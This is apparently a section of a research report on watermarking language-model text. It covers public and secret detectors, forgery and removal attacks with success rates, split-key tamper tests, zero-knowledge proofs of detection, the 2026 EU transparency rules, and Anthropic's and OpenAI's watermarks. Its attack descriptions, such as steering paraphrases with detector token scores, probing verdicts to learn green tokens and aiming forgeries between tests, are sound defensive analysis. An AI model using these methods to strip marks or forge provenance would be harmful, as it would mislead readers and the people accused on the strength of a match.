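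These two conditions still allow some forgery. If the method of hiding signatures is public, a forger can copy one genuine block, extract its signature from the block after it, and hide that signature in a second block with different content. The detector will flag the result even though half of it is the forger's work, but recovery returns only the genuine half. A detector can also require a chain of r blocks, all but the last of which must be close to consecutive blocks of one output. This leaves the forger a smaller share of the text, but the detector no longer flags shorter quotations.

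### Which edits the theorem covers

The concrete versions measure closeness by Hamming distance between bit strings, so they cover only substitutions. If a token is 16 bits long, replacing it with another token changes about eight bits on average, but replacing it with a two-token word shifts all the bits that follow. The detector tries every starting position, so it can realign at the next block, but it loses the damaged one. Someone who adds a word near the middle of every second block would therefore remove the watermark. Lin, Shahabi and Song expect signatures that are robust to insertions and deletions to be achievable.

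They describe two versions, which hide the signature in the text in different ways. Both also need an ordinary signature scheme and a collision-resistant hash, one for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

| | Only the provider can check | Anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| What hides the signature | An ideal pseudorandom code | Hashes of short pieces of text, as in the first signature scheme |
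| Edits tolerated | Substitutions in a fixed share of the bits | Substitutions in a share that shrinks as the security level rises, with the first piece of each block intact |
| Further assumption | A strong form of LPN | The hash functions behave like random ones |

The first version survives far more editing, but it keeps the detector secret and needs text with very high entropy. As printed, the theorem requires more than two bits of min-entropy for each bit of text, which is impossible because even a random bit has only one. The error seems to come from a loose bound borrowed from Christ and Gunn, not from a flaw in the method. A sharper bound would still exclude much real text. With the 3.5 bits of entropy per token measured for OPT-1.3B, spread over 16 bits, at least 39% of the bits would disagree with the codeword, and ideal codes can correct less than 25%.

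Christ and Gunn mention another encoding that assigns a single random bit to each token, which concentrates the entropy. The signature would then have to cover the actual words, because if it covered only the assigned bits, a forger could write a completely different text with the same bits.

The second version allows public checking. It hashes each piece of text separately, so one changed word no longer scrambles all the hidden bits that follow, as it does in the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues. But the first piece of each block still determines the mask that hides the signature, so changing one word there makes that signature unreadable. In a text of two blocks, changing a single word at the start of the second removes the mark. The theorem still holds because, under its closeness rule, such a text counts as far from the original. An attacker can find the right place to edit by running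 the public detector.

### How long the text has to be

The publicly detectable version also requires long texts. The first signature scheme hid a 328-bit signature at one bit per four tokens. A robust signature must also carry a collision-resistant hash, typically 256 bits, for a total of 584 bits. At that rate, a rough estimate is 2,340 tokens per block, before any allowance for edits. The detector needs two blocks, or about 4,700 tokens (3,500 words). Someone copying from an arbitrary starting point would have to copy nearly three blocks, or more than 5,000 words, to be sure of including two complete ones.

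Tolerating edits requires longer blocks. To locate errors in 1% of the bits, a hash needs at least 0.08 bits per bit of text, or about 1.3 bits per token. At the rate above, the text can hide only 0.25 bits per token, so the verifier can correct at most about one replaced token in 350, however long the blocks are. The provider could hide more bits in each piece of text, but the number of attempts per piece would grow exponentially, as in the first scheme.

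Lin, Shahabi and Song have shown that a watermark can be publicly checkable, unforgeable and somewhat tolerant of edits, but at these rates it is of little use for essays or chatbot answers. Their framework is modular, so a better way of hiding messages would improve the watermark without requiring a new proof of unforgeability.

### Two watermarks instead of one

In *Two Halves Make a Whole*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) propose that a text carry two publicly detectable watermarks, one robust and one unforgeable. They argue that a single watermark can't have both properties, starting from Fairoze and colleagues' definitions. Suppose the mark must survive whenever a text shares a run of δ tokens with a genuine output, and the detector may flag a text only if it shares a run of k tokens with one.

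If δ is smaller than k, the two requirements contradict each other, because a text whose longest shared run lies between δ and k would have to both pass and fail. If δ is at least k, the requirements are compatible, because no text falls under both, although Fan and colleagues present this case as the other half of a dilemma. Fairoze and colleagues had already put the lengths in the compatible order.

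The stronger part of their argument concerns edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If closeness is measured by shared runs, a copy with one word changed in every sentence counts as unrelated to its source. Fan and colleagues redefine both properties using edit distance and prove that, under their definitions, a single detector that answers only yes or no can't have both. Lin, Shahabi and Song avoid the contradiction by using the same closeness rule for both properties, apart from the gap of one block.

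The reader can check the two watermarks separately. If the unforgeable mark is valid, the reader can attribute the text to the provider. If only the robust mark is present, the text may be an edited output or a forgery, because the robust mark alone doesn't protect against forgery. This is much like checking Cocktail's robust and fragile watermarks, except that here anyone can run the check.

Fan and colleagues implemented their scheme with OPT-2.7B, a small and old model. They report that the scheme embeds the watermark bits with very high probability and reduces text quality only slightly.

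### Why no watermark survives every rewrite

The theorems above cover only edits that keep a text close to its original wording. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) argues that no watermark can survive every change that preserves a text's quality. In Christ and Gunn's summary, finding a random good answer to a prompt is easier for someone who already has one. A detector can't flag random good answers without producing too many false positives. A watermarked model therefore helps its users produce unmarked text.

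An attacker could try to remove the watermark by repeatedly replacing a short passage of the marked answer and keeping the change only if the answer is still good. After enough steps, little of the original wording remains, and the text resembles a random good answer. This depends on the attacker being able to judge whether an answer is still good, and on small changes being able to lead from one good answer to a wide range of others without passing through bad ones. Both conditions are plausible for an essay, where many different texts would do equally well. They are less plausible for a task with only a few acceptable answers, but such a task also leaves little room for a watermark.

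The argument applies to secret and public detectors alike. It concerns removal only, so it places no limit on protection against forgery.

### What the difficulty with images means for text

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* presents experimental evidence from images. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues assume a neural network that gives two pictures similar embeddings if and only if they look alike. The provider signs a picture's embedding and hides the signature in the picture, so a forger shouldn't be able to transfer the signature to a different scene.

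The tested networks fail under attack, so a forger could attach a genuine signature to an unrelated picture. The signature would be secure, but the signed description would fit both pictures. This result doesn't rule out a better network.

Lin, Shahabi and Song argue that property-preserving hashes avoid this problem because they compare the original texts and remain correct even when an attacker chooses the inputs. The same approach would in principle work for images, but comparing images bit by bit is a poor measure of whether they look alike. Hashes exist for a more suitable distance between pixel values, but they rely on a recently proposed assumption and may not be practical.

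For text, too, the hash is reliable because it measures Hamming distance, which is simple and exactly defined. A proof can therefore show that an attacker can't make the comparison give a wrong result. A signature that tolerated paraphrases would need the same guarantee for a measure of meaning, and embeddings don't yet provide one.

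## Public detectors without a cryptographic guarantee

The publicly detectable schemes with proofs need thousands of tokens for each mark, but most texts that people want to check are much shorter. Statistical watermarks work on a few hundred tokens, so some researchers have kept them and looked for a detector that a provider could publish without revealing too much. These researchers can't prove that forgery is hard. They can only try attacks and report how often they succeed, and someone may later find a better attack.

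*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacle to public detection as a tight coupling between writing a watermark and detecting it. The earliest attempt to loosen that coupling for language models used two neural networks.

### One network writes and another detects

*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme called UPV. It works like the green-red scheme, except that a small secret network assigns the colours instead of a key and a pseudorandom function. The network takes five tokens (the candidate and the four before it) and labels the candidate green or red. The software then raises the logits of the green candidates by δ as usual. The network has only 43,000 parameters and added about one millisecond to the 30 that GPT-2 needed for each token.

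The provider keeps this network private and publishes a second one, which reads a whole text and returns a single verdict without showing the colour of any token. To train the second network, the provider generates 10,000 random token sequences, uses the first network to count the green tokens in each, and labels each sequence by whether its z-score passes a threshold. The sequences don't have to be meaningful text, so the training doesn't tie the detector to one kind of writing.

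Both networks share the layers that turn a token into a list of numbers, and the detector relies heavily on this sharing. Liu and colleagues found that without it, the detector's F1 score fell by 72 points on average. The F1 score measures accuracy by combining missed texts and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100.

The claim that UPV is unforgeable rests on an asymmetry between its two networks. Someone with the writing network can compute every colour in a text and add them up, while someone with only the detecting network learns whether the total is high. That result depends on about 200 colours and doesn't reveal any individual colour. Liu and colleagues compare this to asymmetric cryptography, but the comparison is loose because UPV's security isn't based on a hard mathematical problem.

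They tested the claim with two attacks. In the first, the attacker labels 10,000 random sequences with the public detector and trains a copy of the writing network until its average colours agree with those labels. The copy's colour predictions became less accurate as the window grew, and eventually were no better than guessing. They estimate that a forger needs a copy with an F1 score above 90. The second attack counts which words follow the 181 most common prefixes, much like the counting attack on green-red. It worked only with small windows, because even the most common four-token prefix made up only 0.008% of the text.

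On passages of about 200 tokens from three small models, the public detector's F1 score was between 97.5 and 99.8, slightly below that of counting green tokens directly. For GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, the threshold was z = 1, which would flag about 16% of unmarked texts under the usual formula. The measured rate was below 1%, probably in part because the share of green tokens in human text isn't one half under this network. With LLaMA-7B, human texts scored around −1 on average instead of 0. A provider therefore has to measure the false positive rate because the formula can't be relied on to give it. Each test used only 500 human texts, so a reported rate of 0.2% is a single text, and the sample is too small to support a claim of one error in a thousand.

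### A forger doesn't need to learn the rule

The asymmetry protects the rule that decides the colours, but a forger only needs a text that the detector flags. The forger can keep whichever words raise the score, as Pang and colleagues did through a detection interface. With UPV, the forger has the whole network on their own computer, so query limits don't apply and they can calculate which changes would raise its output most. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the rule in both of their attacks, so those attacks are poor evidence about this kind of forgery.

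Liu and colleagues did anticipate one version of this attack. An attacker can learn which tokens are green in the last position of a text by changing only that token and watching the detector's confidence. UPV therefore treats a text as a loop, so that the last tokens help decide the colours of the first ones. Changing the last token then also recolours the first four, which makes its own effect on the confidence harder to isolate. An attacker could probably still isolate that effect by repeating the test with many different openings and averaging the results.

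Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can also make a neural detector give a confidently wrong answer. In work on images, a surrogate is a network that a provider trains to imitate a secret detector and publishes in its place. Imadache, Giboulot and Furon examined such detectors in *Evaluating the Security of Public Surrogate Watermark Detectors* (2025), and later work on image watermarks cites their results as evidence that neural detectors are extremely brittle, whether the attacker has the network or only its answers. Attackers have less room with text than with images, because they can't change a word by an imperceptible amount. But UPV's public detector is also a surrogate, and a good F1 score on ordinary passages doesn't measure how it behaves on text written to fool it.

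The case that the watermark resists removal is even weaker. Liu and colleagues assume that the person removing it has no access to the detector, because access would make removal easy by trial and error. Publishing the detector violates that assumption. They tested whether the watermark survives one rewrite by GPT-3.5, and the F1 score fell by only 6.7 points on average. However, those tests used windows of one and two tokens. Resistance to forgery depends on a larger window, which usually makes a watermark easier to destroy. In two of the six tests, the public detector's false positive rate after rewriting was 17% to 18%.

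### What each level of access gives an attacker

UPV's designers mostly asked whether a detector reveals the rule. Milis and colleagues asked a more practical question, which is how much better attackers do with a public detector than without one. They distinguish four levels of access:

- No detector: the attacker edits blindly, as with most watermarks in use.
- A yes-or-no answer: the detector returns only its verdict.
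- A p-value: the detector returns the strength of the evidence for the whole text.
- Token scores: the detector returns a score for every token.

The removal attacks targeted watermarked answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote to 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum. These answers averaged 360 tokens. The forgery attacks started from human answers to questions from the same forum. Attackers either had a smaller Qwen model rephrase the whole text or replaced individual words with substitutes that another model proposed.

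If the detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, an attacker removing the watermark tries increasingly free paraphrases and stops at the first one that passes as unmarked. If it gives token scores, the attacker can use them to steer the choice of each token. In the standard setting, a forger's rephrasing model multiplies each candidate token's probability by its number r, so a token with r = 0.1 becomes nine times less likely relative to one with r = 0.9. To remove the watermark, the model divides by r instead.

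The table gives the success rates when the provider has published every key. Word edits were limited to 10% of the text.

| Scheme | Removal by rephrasing, no detector | Removal by rephrasing, yes-or-no | Removal by rephrasing, token scores | Forgery by rephrasing, yes-or-no | Forgery by rephrasing, token scores | Forgery by word edits, token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 20.8% | 56.3% |
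| Gumbel-max, two keys | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 6.2% | 48.3% |
| Green-red, one key | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 1.1% | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| Green-red, two keys | 95.2% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 0.9% | 38.8% | 1.9% |

Rephrasing alone removes most watermarks. Seeing the detector's yes-or-no answer raises the removal rate by only 4 to 11 percentage points, and lets the attacker change the text slightly less. Forgery succeeds well above chance only when the detector reveals token scores, so Milis and colleagues rule out releasing a fully transparent detector.

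Word edits forge Gumbel-max about half the time but almost never forge green-red, and a rough calculation shows why. Under green-red with γ = 0.25, a human text of 220 tokens needs about 20 more green tokens than expected by chance to be flagged as watermarked at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The forger can make only about 22 edits, and each adds at most one green token at the edited position, so nearly all of them would have to work. Under Gumbel-max, the text's score has to rise by about 49, or 2.2 per edit. Replacing a token whose r is close to 0 with one whose r is 0.9 adds 2.3, and substitutes with a higher r add more.

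Token scores are a risk even if the provider reports only a p-value. The p-value is a known function of the total score, so an attacker can compute the total from it. Submitting a text with and without a token then reveals that token's score. The method is exact when the attacker writes a text from left to right, because adding a token at the end doesn't change the scores of earlier tokens. It takes at least twice as many queries as reading the scores directly, and a provider could limit the number of queries.

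The near-chance result for yes-or-no answers deserves less confidence than the others because the published tests didn't cover a more patient attack. A forger could trim a genuine watermarked text until it falls just short of the detection threshold, then test words by adding each one to the end. Under a green-red scheme, the verdict would change only if the added word was green, so each query would reveal one word's colour. A forgery of 220 tokens might take several hundred queries or more. Milis and colleagues mention two possible defences, rate limits and random answers for texts close to the threshold, but leave both to future work.

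### Publishing one key of two

If publishing a watermark's key would let people forge it, a provider can publish only part of the watermark. Shariq Bashir's *Asymmetric Watermarking for Large Language Models with Public and Private Verification* (2026) does this with the green-red scheme. According to Milis and colleagues, it has public and private green tokens and favours each kind by a different amount. As with any published key, a match on the public part alone doesn't prove where a text came from.

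Milis and colleagues trace the idea of publishing part of a key to a 1997 watermark for video. Their version builds on TextSeal, a Gumbel-max watermark from Meta that already uses two keys to make a model's answers more varied. For each token, the software picks one of the two keys with equal probability and samples with it. The provider publishes one key in a detector and keeps the other secret. Milis and colleagues call these the public and private keys, but both are ordinary watermark keys, so anyone who holds either one can use it to generate watermarked text.

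Nobody can tell afterwards which key was used to choose each token, so a detector scores every token under each key it has. The public detector uses only S_pub, the total under the public key. The provider can also compute S_priv, the total under the private key, and run a full test on the average of the two.

Suppose a model has two equally likely options at each of 360 steps, and each of two keys picks about half the tokens. A token scores 1.5 on average under the key that picked it and 1 under the other key. Each key's total should then be about 450, compared with 360 for unmarked text. The standard deviation of one key's total is about 19, so the gap is 4.7 standard deviations. Averaging the two totals reduces the standard deviation to about 13.4, so the same gap is 6.7 standard deviations. In the measurements, the median p-value for genuine answers likewise fell from about one in six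 million with the public key alone to one in eight trillion with both keys.

Splitting the key makes the public detector less accurate than the full test. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the public detector missed 9% of the genuine answers, compared with 1.7% for the full test. The gap was much larger for short texts. On the first 100 tokens of each answer, the public detector recognised only 24.6% and the full test 57.7%. Results were far worse for Gemma 3, a model with less entropy, at its ordinary temperature, where the public detector recognised 1.6% and the full test 6.4%. A negative result from the public detector on a single paragraph is therefore very weak evidence that the text has no watermark.

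### Comparing the two halves

An attacker with the public detector can steer S_pub but has no way to see S_priv. Milis and colleagues use the resulting imbalance as evidence of tampering. Their statistic is

T = S_pub − S_priv.

If nobody has attacked a text, the keys are interchangeable and T is as likely to be positive as negative, whether or not the text is watermarked. A forger who uses the public detector raises S_pub and makes T too high, while someone who uses it to remove the watermark makes T too low.

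To judge whether T is unusually large, the provider needs to know how much it varies by chance, and there is no simple formula for that in watermarked text. The sign-flip test avoids the problem. It takes the difference between the two scores at each token, flips the sign of each difference at random, adds them up, and repeats this 50,000 times. If the keys are interchangeable, the flipped totals are just as likely as the real one. The p-value for forgery is

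(1 + the number of flipped totals at least as large as T) / (1 + 50,000).

For a text of three tokens with differences of 3, 1 and −0.5, T is 3.5. Two of the eight possible sign combinations give a total of at least 3.5, so the exact p-value is 0.25. A text of several hundred tokens has far more combinations, so the test can reach very small p-values. The test is valid only if the software chooses the keys with equal probability. Otherwise, the differences would lean to one side even in genuine text.

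The provider combines the tests in two stages:

1. It runs the full test to decide whether the text is watermarked.
2. If the answer is yes, it tests whether T is too high, which would suggest forgery. If the answer is no, it tests whether T is too low, which would suggest removal.

Each test has a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Either test can wrongly flag an unmarked text, so the provider will mislabel about two in a thousand such texts as watermarked or tampered with. A genuine answer that passes the first stage undergoes only the forgery test, which flagged 0.17% of 5,992 genuine, unaltered texts.

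The second stage makes token scores much less useful for removal. Rephrasing without a detector got past both stages about 81% of the time. When the attacker used token scores to steer the rephrasing, the public detector missed every text, but only 63% got past both stages. With word edits, the detector helps when the attacker changes few words. When 10% of the words were changed, 32% of the steered edits succeeded, compared with 7% of those made without the detector. At 20%, the steered edits left such a large imbalance that only 3% succeeded, compared with 27% of the unsteered ones.

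Someone who relies on yes-or-no answers tends to stop editing too early. With word edits to at most 20% of a text, the public detector missed 73% of the edited texts, but the full test still caught all but 4%. The tampering test did not help here, because blind edits weaken both halves equally.

The two stages reduce forgery but don't eliminate it. Forgeries made by editing 20% of the words in a human text passed the public detector 99% of the time and the full test 85% of the time, and 19% remained after the tampering test. Editing 40% of the words pushed the public score so high that the tampering test caught every forgery. Milis and colleagues built the same two-key arrangement for green-red and SynthID-Text watermarks and report that it also caught most attacks that used token scores.

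### Forgers who aim between the two tests

Those forgers ignored the private tests. A forger who knows about them can aim for a public score high enough to pass the full test but not so high that the imbalance reveals the forgery. Milis and colleagues had forgers keep editing until the public p-value was below the threshold of 0.001 by a chosen factor. With a factor of 100, for example, the forger stops at p = 0.00001. The table gives the results for word edits to at most 20% of the text.

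| Factor past the public threshold | Passed the public detector | Passed the full test | Survived both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 44.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 85.1% | 28.8% |

The best result, about 45%, is more than twice what the same edits achieved without this adjustment, and is roughly what one should expect. In an unmarked text of 220 tokens, each total averages 220. By a rough calculation, the full test flags the text as watermarked when the two totals add up to about 508, and the tampering test flags it when S_pub exceeds S_priv by about 65. A forger who raises S_pub to 287 is close to both limits, so success depends on the private total, which the forger can't see. If it is 230, the sum is 517 and the difference 57, and the forgery succeeds. If it is 210, the sum is 497 and the difference 77, and the text fails the full test. The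 private total is above average in about half of all texts, so this forger should succeed about half the time.

A longer text wouldn't change that much, because both limits grow together. The forger can try again with another text, but can't tell which attempts failed without access to the private tests. That uncertainty may deter someone fabricating a single piece of evidence, but it matters less to someone who publishes dozens of forgeries and needs only some to pass.

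The attack requires token scores or at least p-values. Milis and colleagues treat the fully transparent detector as a worst case and expect a real provider to return only a verdict. The forged texts can also read strangely. In a successful forgery with 5% of the words edited, a sentence about complaints against a video game became one about "complaints against launch". Milis and colleagues measured this damage with automatic similarity scores, which don't show whether a reader would notice it.

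Removal succeeds even more often when attackers rephrase the text only as much as needed to get far past the public threshold. This attack evaded both stages 98.7% of the time. Access to the public detector adds little to the existing danger, because freer paraphrasing without any detector succeeded 98% of the time, with somewhat more distortion.

The tampering test can detect only attacks that treat the two keys differently. A piggyback forgery should affect both halves about equally, so T does not detect it. T also fails to detect forgeries made by stealing, because a forger who counts words in the provider's output learns a mixture of both keys, and the forged text carries both. In the tests, counting worked with two tokens of context but succeeded at most 3% of the time with three, the width used in the main experiments. The wider context caused the drop, and the split key offers no extra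 protection against stealing.

Milis and colleagues also tried to make ordinary paraphrasing detectable by giving the public key a wider context than the private one, an idea similar to Cocktail's paired robust and fragile marks. As intended, paraphrasing then weakened the public half faster than the private half. But the full test relies on both halves, and it lost more detections than the tampering test gained.

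The team has a stake in these results, since most of its members work at Meta and they build on Meta's own watermark. They attacked only their own implementations, on open models. Their tests against attackers who know the defence are unusually thorough, and they report their failures. But nobody outside the team has yet shown that the split key withstands attacks designed by someone who wants to break it.

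The arrangement also gives the public only the weaker half of the evidence. Nearly every forgery in the last table passes the public detector, and only the provider can run the private test. If a forgery embarrasses the provider, outsiders again have only its claim that the text failed the private test.

### Proving that a secret detector ran correctly

Readers can check such a claim without seeing the key if it comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. PVMark is one design that uses these proofs for language model watermarks.

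In such a system, the provider first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes its key without revealing it. When someone submits a text, the provider runs the detector and returns the verdict with a proof that it knows a key matching the commitment and that the published detection program gives this verdict when run on the text with that key. Anyone can check the proof. The provider can't change the count of green tokens or use a different threshold, because it then couldn't produce a valid proof.

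This would address Filan's worry about the terrorist's letter without the long texts that hidden signatures need, because the proof is sent separately from the text and the watermark doesn't change. But the provider must express every step of the detector, including the pseudorandom function for each token, as equations the proof system can handle, so a proof takes much more computing than an ordinary check.

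Even with a valid proof, outsiders must take several things on trust. The most important is that the provider marks its text with the key it committed to. A provider that committed to one key and used another could give a valid proof that none of its output was watermarked. Outsiders can test this by asking the chatbot for a few answers and requesting proofs for them, but this only checks the key used for those answers. The provider might use another key, or none, for particular customers.

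A commitment is useful as evidence only if the provider published it before anyone wrote the disputed text. A provider that could choose its key after seeing the text could try keys until one matched. With a detector that flags one unmarked text in a thousand, this would take about a thousand attempts on average. Finding a key that doesn't match a genuine answer would be even easier.

The provider also has to cooperate. It can refuse to run the detector or claim that the service is unavailable, and users can't tell from a missing proof what the answer would have been. In the basic version, people must still send the provider the text they want to check, so they gain no privacy. Attackers can also still use the detector's answers, although the provider can limit how much they learn by proving only that a score is above the threshold, without revealing the score.

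A proof shows that the calculation is correct, not that the provider's model wrote the text. If a forged watermark passes, the provider will produce a valid proof that its key matches a text its model never wrote. But proofs could make the split key more useful. A provider could commit to its private key in advance and, if accused, prove that the disputed text failed the tampering test rather than ask to be believed. The random sign flips would have to come from a source the provider couldn't choose, such as a hash of the text. Such a proof would help against the forgers who used the public detector as a guide, but not against one who had learned both keys by counting words, because the two halves would then agree.

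## Who can check a watermark in 2026, and what a match proves

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark the text their models generate. Anthropic and OpenAI chose secret-key watermarks and let only approved organisations use their detectors, so someone accused because of a match usually can't repeat the test.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. Systems launched before 2 August have until 2 December to comply, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but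 there’s a catch* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Article 50 leaves the choice of method to providers. To guide them, the European Commission released the final Code of Practice on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 50 binds every provider. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other providers must convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission.

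The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), generally requires two layers of marking: a watermark in the content and digitally signed metadata attached to the file. A PDF or Word document needs both. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer or the words on a web page, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words), which include most emails and social media posts, are exempt because current methods can't mark them with even basic reliability. Providers may also log their output, but logging alone doesn't satisfy the Code.

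Article 50(2) also exempts assistive uses of AI, but the Act never defines "assistive", as Puccetti (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission. The term might cover correcting the grammar of something a person wrote.

### Who gets a detector and at what price

Signatories must offer a way to detect their marks by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service. Detection must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. But every signatory must give regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups free access with no limit on volume.

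The public should normally be able to use the detector for any system whose output it may see. Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for watermarks in free-form text because the results may be misleading. Providers can restrict those detectors to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need", a category that includes the groups above. The restriction has to end when more reliable methods become standard, but the Code gives no date.

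That list includes many likely accusers, such as universities and newspapers, but almost none of the people they might accuse. It leaves out students and freelance writers. The list only gives examples, so a provider could also admit a defence lawyer or a court's expert, but it doesn't have to.

Some of the other rules would help an accused person anyway. Anyone who runs a check can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the submitted text. A student could ask the university for this file and compare its hash with the hash of their own essay. If the two match, nobody altered the essay before testing it or invented the result. The signature proves that the provider issued the result, but unlike the zero-knowledge proofs in the last section, it doesn't prove that the provider ran the detector correctly.

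The Code also addresses part of the privacy problem that Fairoze and colleagues raised. A provider must delete submitted text immediately after checking it and may not use it for other purposes, with a few exceptions such as preventing abuse. Someone with a confidential medical summary would still have to send it to the company, but the company would have made a commitment that regulators can enforce.

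### What the Code requires on forgery

Puccetti had warned the Commission in a study completed in January 2026 that no existing method was both robust and safe from forgery. Combining a watermark with signed metadata doesn't fully solve this, since a forger can strip the metadata and then edit the text.

The final Code deals with forgery only in general terms. Signatories must test their marks against copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and measure whether their systems can detect when someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent a text's origin. The Code sets no maximum success rate for an attacker. Providers decide which attacks are plausible and use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Outside testing is optional. A provider could find that piggyback forgery nearly always works, report this, and argue that nothing better is technically feasible.

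"Reliable" can also mislead. Puccetti counted resistance to forgery as part of reliability. The Code defines reliability as accurate detection of unaltered content of various kinds and lengths, and covers tampering under robustness. A provider's claim that its watermark meets the reliability requirement is therefore not evidence that the watermark resists forgery.

Bontcheva and colleagues also require providers to secure their detectors if uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark, and encourage them to limit how many queries people can make. These measures are hard to reconcile with unlimited free access for researchers, schools and newsrooms. The forgery attack by Pang and colleagues took about 600 queries for a 200-token text. If the detector returned scores, a forger with an account at one approved organisation could run the attack without exceeding any quota. Providers can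 keep traffic logs to catch this, but they would have to distinguish a forger from a researcher testing the same attack.

### Finding the right detector

Each provider has its own key, so a reader who doesn't know which model might have written a text would have to try every detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make this easier in at least one of four ways:

- a standard interface that passes queries to the relevant providers' detectors
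- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others
- another solution that works comparably well

Puccetti suggested a central verifier that checks a text for signed metadata and, if it finds none, sends the text to every participating provider. This is convenient, but false positives accumulate across providers. If 20 providers each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked text is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 2,000, which would make it miss more genuine marks.

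A signpost avoids most of these extra tests. Anyone can read it, so a forger can probably copy it too. But a forged signpost only directs readers to a detector, which would find no watermark. A forged signpost would cause harm mainly if people treated the signpost itself as proof.

### Anthropic's watermark

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's tournament scheme. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The mark contains nothing that identifies a user or a conversation. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, users see no label and can't turn the mark off.

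By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before the law took effect. The mark is also present when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or a similar sampling setting. Many developers change these settings for ordinary reasons, so some of Claude's text will lack a reliable mark even if nobody has tried to remove it.

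Detection was still in private preview, open to the kinds of organisation that the Code names and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. However, anyone can use its free tool to check the signed metadata that Claude attaches to images and other supported files.

According to Anthropic, a match means only that Claude may have processed the text at some point. Claude may have only proofread, translated or summarised someone else's work, and people may have changed the result afterwards. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases drafted by people could carry the mark after Claude merely tidied them up. This seems unlikely when Claude makes only a few corrections. Anthropic explains that the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, so a grammar check may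 leave too little to detect.

Translation is different because Claude chooses every word. Someone could write a defamatory article in French and have Claude translate it into English. The English text would carry a genuine watermark, although every claim in it came from a person. This isn't forgery as defined in this report, because Claude produced the wording, but it could be used to embarrass Anthropic without stealing a key or editing a watermarked text. Claude might refuse to translate plainly hateful material, but a false claim in neutral language would be harder for it to recognise.

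### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI took much longer to release a text watermark. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a method for detecting ChatGPT's text had been ready for about a year while the company debated whether to use it (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new method, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

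The watermark was due to reach eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex over the following weeks, and it is on by default for them. Developers anywhere can turn it on for selected models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. Engadget reports that the detector doesn't identify users or reveal their conversations.

A technical description from OpenAI, quoted in iDNES.cz's *ChatGPT bude v EU označovat své výstupy. Konec podvádění s AI?*, suggests that textGrain is related to Gumbel-max. It uses the key to generate Gumbel random variables, which gave Gumbel-max its name, and links them to the model's choice of tokens by solving an optimal transport problem, which means matching one probability distribution to another at the lowest cost. The method also adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in problems of this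 kind usually keeps the matching from becoming too rigid. As with other secret-key watermarks, the detector needs only the text and the key, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*.

OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. On writing about psychology, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports a target false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in many of the academic tests described earlier.

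None of the results in this press coverage measures forgery, but the editing test suggests how well piggyback forgery would work. A 400-token passage has about 300 words. If someone can replace 30 of them and the detector still finds the mark two times in three, changing "unsafe" to "safe" will hardly ever remove it. These figures don't show whether an attacker could learn textGrain's rule from its output. According to Engadget, OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, which would let outsiders try the stealing attacks on copies with their own keys.

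### Google's SynthID-Text

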